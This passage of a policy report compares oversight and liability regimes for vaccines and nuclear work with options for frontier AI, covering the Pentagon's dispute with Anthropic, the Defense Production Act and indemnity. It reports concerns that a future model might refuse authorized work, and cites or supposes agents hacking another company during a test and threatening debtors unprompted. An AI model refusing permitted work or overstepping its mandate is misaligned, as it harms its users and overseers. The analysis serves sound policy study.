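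For Covid vaccines, which healthy people would take, the FDA asked for much more. On October 6, 2020, despite White House resistance, it published its rule that trial participants be followed for a median of two months. Serious side effects of earlier vaccines had mostly appeared within about six weeks, so two months would usually be long enough to see them.

On September 8, the heads of nine vaccine makers had already publicly pledged to apply to the FDA only after a large late-stage trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. No law required the pledge, but because the FDA normally acts on a company's application, an official who wanted an early vaccine would have had to overcome both the agency and the manufacturers.

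Pfizer applied on November 20. The FDA's outside advisers discussed the data in public on December 10 and voted 17 to 4, with one abstention, that the benefits outweighed the risks. The agency authorized Pfizer's vaccine the next day for people aged 16 and over. Newspapers reported that the White House chief of staff had told the FDA commissioner to authorize it that day or resign, which the commissioner disputed. The agency authorized Moderna's vaccine a week later.

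Regulatory caution meant that the United States authorized the vaccine nine days after Britain, at a time when more than 2,000 Americans were dying of Covid each day. A checker with the power to refuse AI models would face similar complaints about delay, and some of them would be justified.

The power to withdraw proved just as important. On April 13, 2021, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. After about 6.8 million doses, six women had developed a rare and dangerous blood clot, and one had died. At less than one case per million doses, a trial that vaccinated 20,000 people would usually include no cases. The company's trial did include one, but investigators could not link it to the vaccine at the time.

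The pause was only a recommendation, but federal vaccination sites, pharmacies and states followed it almost at once. Ten days later the agencies lifted it and added a warning. In May 2022, the FDA restricted the vaccine to adults who could not or would not take a different one. The agencies could change the conditions of use as evidence arrived, and they knew roughly where the remaining doses were. A developer can act even faster when a model runs on its own servers, because it can switch the model off, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

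### Readiness reviews and the directors' letters

At the Energy Department's nuclear sites, a contractor must show that it is ready before it starts a hazardous operation. Its managers first declare that the building, equipment and staff are ready. A contractor team then checks this by watching staff carry out procedures and emergency drills. For the most hazardous work, a separate federal team repeats the check, and a designated official decides whether the work can start. The official can require the contractor to fix particular faults first.

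Similar reviews apply after a long shutdown or a serious safety problem. In June 2013, the director of Los Alamos paused work in the laboratory's plutonium facility because of weaknesses in its precautions against an accidental nuclear chain reaction. Restarting the riskiest work took years. The operator could stop work on its own but needed the department's agreement to resume.

An AI laboratory could copy that rule by letting its director halt an agent's trial immediately but requiring a federal team to agree before the trial resumes. But the reviewers at nuclear sites work for the sponsor, so a sponsor in a hurry could press them to approve a restart.

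Using a nuclear weapon is a separate decision, which only the president can make. The laboratories have no say over when to use one or against whom, but they advise on whether the weapons are safe and would work. Every year the directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia assess the weapons they are responsible for. Each must also say whether a nuclear test is needed to resolve any doubt, and must have a team of experts challenge the laboratory's conclusions.

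By law, the secretaries of defense and energy must send these assessments to the president unaltered, though they can add comments. The president must then forward both the assessments and the comments to Congress. This ensures that the president and Congress receive the directors' views, but it doesn't give the directors a veto. For an AI project, the operator's chief scientist could write a similar letter before each major deployment, so that officials who wanted the model deployed could disagree with any warning in the letter but not remove it.

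| Power | Covid vaccine | Nuclear weapon | Commercial frontier model in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | FDA, after the company applies | President, for use | Developer |
| Refuse | FDA, or the company by not applying | President | Developer, or a customer for its own use |
| Set conditions | FDA | President and military commanders | Developer and customer, by contract |
| Withdraw | FDA or the company | President and the responsible departments | Developer for models it hosts, customer for copies it controls |

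### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The most important American dispute over conditions of use began with a contract between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The department had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

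Anthropic's policy allowed military users to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In the fall of 2025, the Defense Department asked the company to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended this demand to all AI companies by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

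On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Formal supply chain risk designations under two laws followed on March 3. A day later, the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close here" to a deal.

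The Pentagon argued that elected officials and their commanders should decide how to fight within the law. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. According to Michael, the company's leaders had said in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either restriction. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. News reports linked this to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the government's lawyer later warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines". A commander who plans around one version of a model needs to know that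 the next version will do the same job.

Anthropic based its case on what its models could safely do. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that surveillance law did not account for how much AI could reveal about Americans from the data it collects. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier. The company could not see what the military asked Claude, or alter or shut down a copy installed on military systems. Before the designation, Amodei had confirmed that Anthropic did not object to the use one of its executives had questioned.

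One restriction raises the technical question of whether a model can tell a soldier from a farmer. The model's developer has useful knowledge about this, though the Pentagon can also run tests. The other restriction raises the question of how far the government may watch its own citizens. That is for Congress and the courts to decide, and neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon has special authority to answer it.

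### The two court rulings

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The law behind this designation concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit the definition. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Lin rejected the wider bans covering federal agencies and military contractors, but accepted that the Pentagon "is undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

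On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on the other designation, which relied on a broader law from 2018. The majority said the law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Because Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a future version would refuse authorized work. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

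Judge Karen Henderson dissented. As Bot Mutiny reports, she read "manipulate" as requiring deliberate subversion and deception, which would not cover a contractor that openly enforced its published terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar the model from defense work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Lin's ruling still blocks the government-wide ban and the order barring all business with military contractors (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

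On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A bipartisan group of former officials backed the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", Vincent (2026) reported for the news site DefenseScoop. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would.

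The open question in the case is how far the government may punish a supplier for attaching conditions to a product; nobody disputes that a customer may refuse the product. If the September ruling stands, a company that openly tells the Pentagon its model is unsafe for some purpose, and insists on a contract term restricting that use, risks the same treatment as a suspected saboteur. Some suppliers would probably stop giving such warnings, and the Pentagon would lose information it needs to use the models safely.

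### How far the Defense Production Act reaches

Hegseth also threatened to force Anthropic to supply the government. That threat is somewhat inconsistent with the designation, since it implies that Claude is essential to national defense, while the designation implies that Claude endangers it.

Legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the law's reach depends on what the government demands. The government routinely uses the Act to put defense orders first, as Operation Warp Speed did for vaccine makers. The president can also require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate services "upon such conditions" as he or she considers necessary. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so courts have said little about its limits.

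If the Pentagon demanded the same Claude model without the two contractual restrictions, its lawyers could argue that the government only wanted an existing product on new terms, since the weights were unchanged. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions were part of its service and that it didn't sell unrestricted Claude to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks that neither argument is certain to win, but that the broad wording on allocation somewhat favors the government.

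A demand to retrain Claude so that the model itself stopped refusing certain requests would be harder to defend. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and Congress did not clearly say that the Act can force a company to make one. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company can normally reject a priority order for something it does not supply, though the department can direct otherwise. The government's best reply is that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology.

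Forcing a developer to retrain a model might also violate freedom of speech if courts treat training choices as editorial decisions. Rozenshtein compares the problem to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A judge in New York refused one request. But the FBI relied on a general law about court orders, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly lets the government compel companies.

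The legal distinction between demanding access to a model and demanding its retraining could be hard to maintain in practice. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier laboratory, imagines that the government wins access to Claude without the contractual limits, but the model still refuses some military requests. Officials would then have to demand retraining, where their legal position is weaker. The essay also predicts that researchers would leave and that the compelled model would fall behind its competitors within months.

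That scenario is speculation, but the court record supports part of it. A Claude model does not change once it is installed, so a single successful order would give the Pentagon a model that gradually became outdated. To stay at the frontier, the Pentagon would need an unwilling Anthropic to keep training and delivering new models. The Act may be more useful as a threat, and Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat changed the company's behavior.

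The Act was due to expire at the end of September 2026, but the government was still using it in October. President Trump invoked it on October 22 to expand petroleum production, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026). Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes money under the Act going to a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Both cases involve the government's power to spend, but Congress has usually extended that power together with the power to compel, which probably survives too.

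Critics object to how widely presidents now use the Defense Production Act. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) calls it a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention. For AI, Congress could limit the Act to existing products and require a public safety finding before the government compels any deployment. The Pentagon could still buy a model quickly, but it could not make a developer remove safeguards in secret.

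### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would deploy Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for defensive cybersecurity work instead of releasing it to everyone. It briefed senior officials at several agencies before anyone outside the company had access, and later gave access to government partners. The decision was Anthropic's, because the officials had no legal power to approve or forbid the release.

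Some of those officials worked for a government that, less than six weeks earlier, had ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On April 17, Amodei discussed possible collaboration with White House officials. Around that time, news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos. Lin found this hard to reconcile with a real fear that the company would sabotage its software.

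The episode suggests that a developer can act cautiously without an order. It also gave a private company unusual influence, because organizations with early access could find and repair flaws in their software before others. A competitor with an equally capable model could have released it to the public the next day. The June executive order now gives the government a role in choosing early users, but only for companies that volunteer.

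### Proposals for a federal power to block releases

A bill under negotiation in the Senate would let government officials block the release of certain advanced models they judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Developers would also have a legal duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were leading the talks with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. As of mid-September, they had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

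A power to block a release is weaker than the FDA's power over vaccines, which cannot be sold until the agency approves them. An AI model could go on sale unless officials blocked it in time. If a developer gave two weeks' notice and the tests took six, the model would reach the public four weeks before officials had their results. Congress could make dangerous models wait, as in OpenAI's blueprint, and it could let officials extend a deadline only if they gave reasons to a court.

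Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released a competing framework on October 7. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology set safety standards, and would require independent audits and continuous testing by the government and outside groups. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the framework leaves enforcement for later. If the final law let officials withdraw a model, continuous testing would help them decide when to do so.

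The Anthropic cases suggest caution about who should hold the power to block a release. Lin found that officials had used national security to punish a critic. The appeals court found no such link in the case before it, but it was reluctant to question the Pentagon's judgment. When it refused to suspend the designation in April, it gave more weight to military needs during a conflict than to the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A court might weigh a developer's challenge to a blocked release the same way.

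The official who can block a model should not negotiate its purchase. In the Pentagon's case, Michael negotiated the contract and wrote the risk assessment, although the department's rules assigned that assessment to its intelligence chief. An independent reviewer could publish which tests a model failed, withhold dangerous details from the public, and let a judge see them when reviewing the decision.

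### Limits that apply before release

Refusing a release does not stop a company from building a more powerful model or using it internally. A capability limit would apply earlier, as would Belfield's plan to require a safety case before training. Developers could also agree among themselves not to exceed a certain capability level without adequate safeguards.

The hard part is deciding who judges whether the safeguards are adequate. If the companies judge one another, developers as a group still make the final decision, and an agreement among competitors to hold back products could also lead to an antitrust suit. A government could solve both problems by setting the limits in law and having an independent checker judge the safeguards.

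### What trials and records could decide

Trials could settle part of the argument over autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, Anthropic and an outside laboratory could agree on a set of simulated targets before testing, then compare the model's mistakes with those of trained operators. If the model made no fatal errors in 30,000 independent trials, the testers could be about 95% confident that its fatal error rate in those conditions was below one in 10,000. A poor result would justify Anthropic's restriction on technical grounds, but after a good result under realistic conditions, the company would need a moral argument for keeping it.

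Testing could not settle the argument over mass surveillance, because critics might worry even more about a perfectly accurate system. Congress would have to decide what the government may collect and what it may use AI to infer.

To learn who makes the best release decisions, researchers could ask the developer, the customer and an independent checker to record their judgments separately before each release. A year later, they could count the harmful releases each would have stopped and the harmless ones each would have delayed. Suppose the checker would have stopped eight of ten harmful releases but delayed 15 harmless ones by a month. Preventing those harms would justify the delays if the harms included deaths and the delays mostly meant lost sales. Researchers would lack this evidence for models that nobody released, but they could get some of it from small, closely watched trials.

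Drills could show whether anyone can withdraw a model in practice. In March, the Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. In September, it still expected to need until October to move all its classified work to other models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Officials could switch off a faulty model much faster in an emergency, but they would need to know beforehand which operations could continue without it. A sponsor could run such a drill before approving each deployment and refuse any use that had no working substitute.

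## Liability: who pays for harm, and what indemnity does to care

Withdrawing a faulty model does not compensate the people it has already hurt. Normally they could sue the developer, which gives developers a reason to be careful. Governments that want risky work done often remove the threat of a lawsuit. Contractors say they could not otherwise take the work, because a single accident might bankrupt them. Critics answer that a company with little at risk in court lacks one of the main reasons to be careful.

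The government can protect a company from liability with an immunity, which bars injured people from bringing most or all claims, or with an indemnity, which lets them sue but has the government pay what the company owes. Operation Warp Speed relied on an immunity, while the national laboratories rely on an indemnity. SEMATECH's members got only limited antitrust relief, which did not affect liability for injuries.

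### Vaccine makers and the PREP Act

The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005 (PREP Act) protects companies that make or distribute products against a declared health emergency. An injured person can sue only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, so even extreme carelessness is not enough. The company must have deliberately pursued a wrongful purpose, known that it had no justification, and ignored an obvious risk of harm that was very likely to outweigh the benefits. If federal drug law covers the conduct, the claim also generally fails unless the government has successfully taken enforcement action. During the pandemic, the department that could take such action was also helping to run the vaccine program.

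Everyone else must apply to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, in the same department. According to GAO, applicants must file within one year of receiving the product and provide medical evidence that it directly caused a serious injury or death. HRSA runs the program, and its *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) gives these totals as of June 1, 2026.

| | All products since fiscal 2010 | Covid products only |
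|---|---|---|
| Claims filed | 14,760 | 14,152 |
| Still pending | 6,756 | 6,745 |
| Denied | 7,855 | 7,298 |
| Found eligible | 149 | 109 |
| Paid | 90 | 60 |

Fewer than 2% of decided claims were eligible. That alone does not show that the program is unfair, because people often fall ill after a vaccination for unrelated reasons. But 73% of the denials were for missing medical records or a missed deadline, so officials never considered what had caused the injury. Among claims decided on the medical evidence, about 8% succeeded. The program has also been slow. GAO found that by June 2024 the program had decided only a quarter of the claims it had received.

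The deadline would cause particular trouble with AI. If a hospital installed software containing a flaw that an AI model had written, and criminals found the flaw 14 months later, a one-year limit that started at installation would already have passed.

Vaccine makers had reasons to be careful even with immunity from liability, because they needed the FDA's permission to sell and a dangerous vaccine would hurt sales of their other drugs. An AI developer with the same immunity would not need a regulator's permission to sell.

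### Nuclear contractors and the Price-Anderson Act

The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 to encourage nuclear power, covers commercial reactors and the Energy Department's contractors in different ways. A person harmed by a contractor's nuclear accident can sue, generally under the law of the state where it happened. The department pays any damages the contractor owes, up to a limit that is now about $16.6 billion per accident in the United States (Department of Energy, 2025). If claims exceed the limit, the president must send Congress a plan for paying them in full, but Congress does not have to adopt it.

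The Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) explains why this system is relatively favorable to victims. The system covers anyone who might be liable, including suppliers and parties with no connection to the plant, such as an airline whose badly maintained plane crashes into a reactor. Victims therefore don't have to work out which company can afford to pay. One federal court hears all the cases, and after a release that does substantial damage off the site, victims don't have to prove that anyone was at fault.

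Payment can still take a very long time. Landowners near Rocky Flats sued in 1990 and did not settle until 2016, for $375 million.

The indemnity applies even if the contractor caused the accident through gross negligence or willful misconduct. In 1988 Congress required it in every department contract involving nuclear risk and raised the limit from $500 million to $9.43 billion. Since contractors would now have even less to fear from lawsuits, Congress let the department fine them for breaking nuclear safety rules. The maximum fine in the U.S. Code is $100,000 a day for each violation, before adjustments for inflation.

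Congress then exempted many of the contractors with the most dangerous work from the fines. The exemption covered seven named institutions that ran nine laboratories, including all three nuclear weapons laboratories. In 2005 Congress repealed it for new contracts. Nonprofit operators now pay fines, but the total cannot exceed one year's fee under the contract. A university therefore risks its income from the laboratory but not its endowment.

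### Whether contractors would refuse the work

Brown (2021), writing for a group of Energy Department contractors, says the potential liability is too great for most of them to risk without indemnity. The contractors have an obvious interest in saying so, but evidence from the insurance market supports the claim. The only known American provider of nuclear liability insurance routinely declines to cover the department's contractors. In 1998 it estimated that it could offer each of them at most $200 million of cover. Insuring 60 main contractors would have cost $30 million to $120 million a year and bought about 2% of the protection the government was already providing.

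The Department of Energy goes further and argues that indemnity makes the work safer. It says that without indemnity the best contractors would leave and worse ones would replace them, and that only indemnified contractors and their suppliers are subject to the fines. The first point is plausible, but the second is weak because Congress could impose the same fines on contractors without indemnifying them.

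Unlike nuclear contractors, AI companies already sell their products to the public and to federal agencies without a comparable indemnity, so they would probably not need one to sell the government another chatbot. They might need one to build a model for offensive cyber operations, where a single escape could damage thousands of businesses and insurers have no record of past losses to use in setting a price.

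### The waste drum that burst in 2014

On February 14, 2014, a drum of plutonium-contaminated waste burst in a government repository 2,150 feet under the New Mexico desert and released radioactive material. The Department of Energy's *DOE Issues WIPP Radiological Release Phase II Investigation Report* (2015) traced the accident to Los Alamos, where workers had packed the drum two months earlier. They had mixed nitrate salts with an organic cat litter, used to absorb liquid, and the two reacted and produced heat.

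Investigators mainly blamed Los Alamos National Security, the consortium that then ran the laboratory, for failing to understand and follow the right procedures. They also faulted the federal field office responsible for checking those procedures, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *DOE Accident Investigation Board Concludes*. The sponsor was therefore punishing its operator for a mistake its own staff had missed.

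The penalty was severe for such a contract. The consortium received $6.25 million of the $63.4 million in fees it could have earned for 2014, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Los Alamos lab contractor loses $57 million over nuclear waste accident* (2015). The government based the cut on a "first-degree performance failure". The ordinary performance grades alone would probably have cost the consortium much less. In its *Fiscal Year 2014 Performance Evaluation Report* (2014), the National Nuclear Security Administration rated the consortium's operations unsatisfactory but its weapons work very good, and noted that it had met all 127 of its main weapons milestones.

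The government also withdrew a one-year extension it had already granted and refused another, which had previously been a formality, according to *More WIPP Fallout* by the advocacy group Nuclear Watch New Mexico. The consortium eventually lost the contract to Triad, but the laboratory's safety problems continued. In October 2023 the government cited Triad for violations connected with a radioactive release inside the plutonium facility (National Nuclear Security Administration, *Preliminary Notice of Violation*, 2023).

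In its violation notices for the 2014 case, the Department of Energy did not propose any of the fines that Congress created in 1988, because Los Alamos National Security and the repository's operator had already lost most of their fees. After a later violation of worker safety rules at Los Alamos, the government calculated a possible fine of $139,500 but dropped it because the event had already counted in the fee decision, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *Preliminary Notice of Violation* (2019). A fine that small would hardly matter to an operator with $60 million at stake, and in practice the main financial penalty is the loss of fees.

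New Mexico, which regulates the chemical hazards of the waste, first sought about $54 million in fines. The state settled in January 2016, and the Energy Department agreed to spend more than $70 million on roads and other projects there (New Mexico Environment Department, 2016). The repository took no new waste for about three years, and its recovery cost hundreds of millions of dollars more. The operator lost $57 million in fees, and taxpayers paid most of the rest.

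### An illustration: a $60 million fee against a $5 billion accident

These numbers are invented, though the fee is close to the one at Los Alamos. Suppose a laboratory has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would do $5 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $50 million a year. If the government indemnifies the operator, the operator would lose only its $60 million fee in an accident. Its expected loss is therefore $0.6 million a year, a little over 1% of the expected harm.

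Suppose also that a new safety system would cost $10 million a year and halve the chance of an accident. It would prevent $25 million of expected harm, so it would be worth buying. Whether the operator would want to buy it depends on who pays for the harm.

| Operator's position | Its expected saving each year | Its cost each year | Would it buy the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liable for everything and able to pay | $25 million | $10 million | Yes |
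| Liable for everything but worth only $1 billion | $5 million | $10 million | No |
| Indemnified and paying for its own safety | $0.3 million | $10 million | No |
| Indemnified and reimbursed for safety | $0.3 million | Nothing | Yes |

The second row shows why full liability is not enough. A company worth $1 billion can lose no more than that, so it will ignore the other $4 billion of harm. A small developer with a dangerous model would be in this position.

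The last row is the national laboratories' best defense. Their contracts reimburse reasonable safety costs, so an indemnified operator can buy the system without giving up any profit. But it would also accept a system that cost $40 million and prevented only $25 million of harm, so the government has to check whether a system is worth its cost. If the safety work delayed a project and cost the operator $2 million in performance fees, the operator would lose more than the $0.3 million it expected to save, and would rather do without the system.

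Reimbursement shifts much of the decision about how much care to take to the sponsor, which sets the budget and the deadlines. A sponsor that refuses to pay for the system, or punishes every delay, will get a careless laboratory even if the operator wants to be careful.

The government could leave the company responsible for the first part of any loss, like the deductible on a car insurance policy. Suppose a safety system costs $10 million a year and halves a 1% annual risk of a loss of at least $2 billion. A company that paid for the system itself would break even with a $2 billion deductible, because the system would reduce its expected losses by $10 million a year. The largest AI developers could probably afford that deductible, but most university operators could not.

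### Protection without a special law

A government contractor can escape some lawsuits even if Congress has passed no law protecting its industry. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against the Yearsleys, landowners who lost almost 100 acres of their farm when a contractor built dikes in the Missouri River. It held that the contractor was not liable because the government had lawfully authorized the work and the contractor had done exactly what it was told.

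In *Boyle* (1988), a Marine pilot drowned after a crash because he could not open his helicopter's escape hatch. The Court held that a contractor is not liable for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that only the contractor knew about. The last condition helps safety by giving contractors a reason to disclose those dangers.

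The government has its own immunity. People can generally sue it for its employees' negligence, but not for decisions that involve a policy choice. Together, the developer's and the government's protections can leave a victim with nobody to sue. Suppose the Energy Department orders a model that can open circuit breakers on the power grid without human approval. The developer warns that this is dangerous, but officials decide that speed matters more, and the model later cuts power to a hospital, injuring patients. The developer could argue that it followed precise orders, and the government could argue that its officials made a policy choice. The patients might get nothing, even though both the developer and the officials knew of the danger.

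Agencies can also promise indemnity under Public Law 85-804, a 1958 law on national defense contracts. It covers unusually hazardous risks as well as nuclear ones, so an agency could probably use it for a military AI project without asking Congress. Unlike the Price-Anderson indemnity, this indemnity is optional. An official would have to decide that the risk justified it, and could require the company to carry insurance or meet safety conditions in return. The standard contract clause does not cover losses caused by the willful misconduct of the company's senior managers.

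### Two Supreme Court rulings in 2026

The Supreme Court limited contractors' defenses twice in 2026. The first case concerned GEO Group, which runs an immigration detention center in Colorado. Detainees sued GEO for making them clean without pay, under threat of solitary confinement, and for paying them $1 a day for other work. GEO argued that the government had directed the work, and when the trial judge disagreed, GEO wanted to appeal immediately.

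On February 25, in *GEO Group v. Menocal*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that it could not. The protection in the Yearsleys' case is a defense that a contractor can raise at trial, and it does not excuse the contractor from trial. No justice dissented from the result. An AI developer that claims to have followed government orders may therefore first have to hand over internal documents and answer questions under oath. The public could learn a good deal about an accident from those records, even if the developer eventually won.

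The second case arose from a suicide bombing at an American base in Afghanistan in 2016. The bomber worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, a military contractor. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise him, had let him check out tools he didn't need, which he used to build the bomb, and had not escorted him off the base. Winston Hencely, a soldier who confronted the bomber and suffered permanent brain injuries, sued Fluor for negligence. A lower court threw out the case because it involved combat operations under military command.

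On April 22, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court revived the suit in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* by six votes to three. *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government told it to do what caused the harm. Here the government had neither ordered nor authorized Fluor's conduct, which allegedly broke the military's instructions. Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that such trials would involve courts in military decisions and expose sensitive information, because contractors will defend themselves by blaming the military.

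Lawyers disagree about how much the decision changed. In Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling*, one lawyer says contractors must now show a close link between their conduct and a specific federal policy, while another says the decision "does not change anything". The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) notes that Congress could restore the broader protection by statute, as it has already done for contractors in atomic weapons tests.

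Under *Hencely*, a government contract does not give an AI developer blanket protection from lawsuits. If the Pentagon required a developer to keep a model off the internet and the developer connected it by mistake, the victims could probably sue. The *Boyle* defense would be hard to use for many ordinary failures, because nobody can write precise specifications for everything a model learns in training. It would be stronger if officials had ordered a particular change, such as removing a safeguard. Developers therefore have a reason to get risky orders in writing, which would at least leave a record of who made the decision.

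### Safe harbors for AI developers

Several proposals would protect AI developers from some lawsuits if they met certain safety conditions, an arrangement called a safe harbor. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that the government authorize and oversee competing private bodies that certify frontier developers. If a developer chose to join and met a higher standard of care than the law normally requires, people could not sue it for harm caused by customers who misused its models.

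The protection would cover claims for injury and property loss, but not claims under civil rights or consumer protection laws. Certification would apply to the whole company, including models it used only internally, because Ball expects individual models to change too quickly for any rule based on them to work.

Many cases would depend on whether the harm came from misuse or malfunction. If a criminal tricked a certified developer's model into writing malicious software, the victim could not sue the developer. If the developer's own agents broke into another company during a test, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, no customer would have misused anything, so the protection should not apply. Agents will also produce harder cases. For example, a customer might tell an agent to collect overdue bills, and the agent might threaten people on its own initiative.

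Ball's proposal would replace a court's judgment after an accident with a certifier's judgment before it. That could make developers more careful, since a certifier can demand a repair before anyone is hurt. But a victim of misuse could then sue only the criminal, who usually cannot pay. The proposal would be fairer if certified developers also paid into a compensation fund with better rules than the vaccine program's.

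Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a narrower safe harbor in June 2025. Her RISE Act would protect developers when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use AI to serve clients, if the developer publishes information about how the model works and where it fails. This makes some sense because a doctor can check a model's advice. The bill would do little about catastrophic risks, which mostly involve people with no professional duty to anyone.

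### The House draft on suing developers

On October 7, 2026, a House Democrat released a draft bill that would move the law the other way, making it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers for damages (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Under ordinary negligence law, an injured person usually has to show what the developer did wrong and that it caused the harm. This is difficult when the developer holds the training records and test results, and even its own engineers cannot fully explain the model's behavior.

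Easier lawsuits and a safe harbor could work together, because developers would join Ball's system only if they feared being sued. A law that made suing easier would give them a stronger reason to seek certification. If suing stayed difficult, a developer might decide that the protection was not worth meeting a higher standard of care.

A new liability law would also have to say how it applies to government projects. If it didn't mention them, developers could still use the *Boyle* and *Yearsley* defenses, and the government would keep its immunity for policy choices. People harmed by a state-backed model might then have weaker rights than customers of a private one. Congress could prevent this by making the government pay whenever a contractor escapes liability because it followed orders.

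Commercial nuclear power offers a way to pay victims without using taxpayers' money. After a serious accident, owners of large reactors must contribute up to $165.9 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. Together with ordinary insurance, these contributions make about $16.3 billion available, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Five frontier developers would each have to promise about $3.3 billion to match that sum. This would give each developer a strong reason to worry about the others' safety, though one already in financial trouble might not be able to pay its share.

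### Testing the effect on participation and care

An agency could find out whether AI companies need indemnity by asking for bids on the same project under three sets of terms: full indemnity, indemnity above a $2 billion deductible, and none. Companies would have a reason to bluff by refusing the second and third. To discourage this, the agency could commit to choosing the terms at random after the bids arrived, so that a company that refused some terms would risk losing the work. If good companies bid without indemnity, the agency would not need to offer it to attract them, and the difference between their bids with and without it would show roughly what it was worth to them.

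The effect on care is harder to measure, but the 2005 change in the law provides a test. Nine laboratories had been exempt from safety fines, and each lost its exemption only when it got a new contract, so the change reached them at different times. Researchers could compare serious accidents and near misses before and after each new contract, using laboratories that had never been exempt as a control. If the nine laboratories together had about 450 serious events in the five years before the change, a fall of more than about 13% in the next five would probably not be due to chance. A fall would suggest that even small financial penalties make operators more careful. Finding no change would be weaker evidence that penalties don't affect care, since the fines were small and the department often waived them.

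The researchers would have to account for changes of operator, which sometimes came with the new contracts, and for laboratories that became less willing to report events once they could be fined. Independent records, such as workers' radiation doses, would help show whether a drop in reported events reflected fewer accidents or less reporting.

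## How the duties could be written into one contract

Rules on testing, disclosure, deployment and payment affect one another. An operator that loses its fee for reporting an accident will report fewer accidents, and a reviewer who can block a release needs those reports to decide well. A sponsor would therefore do better to write all four duties into one contract and check that none undermines another.

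### Hastings-Woodhouse's design for a state project

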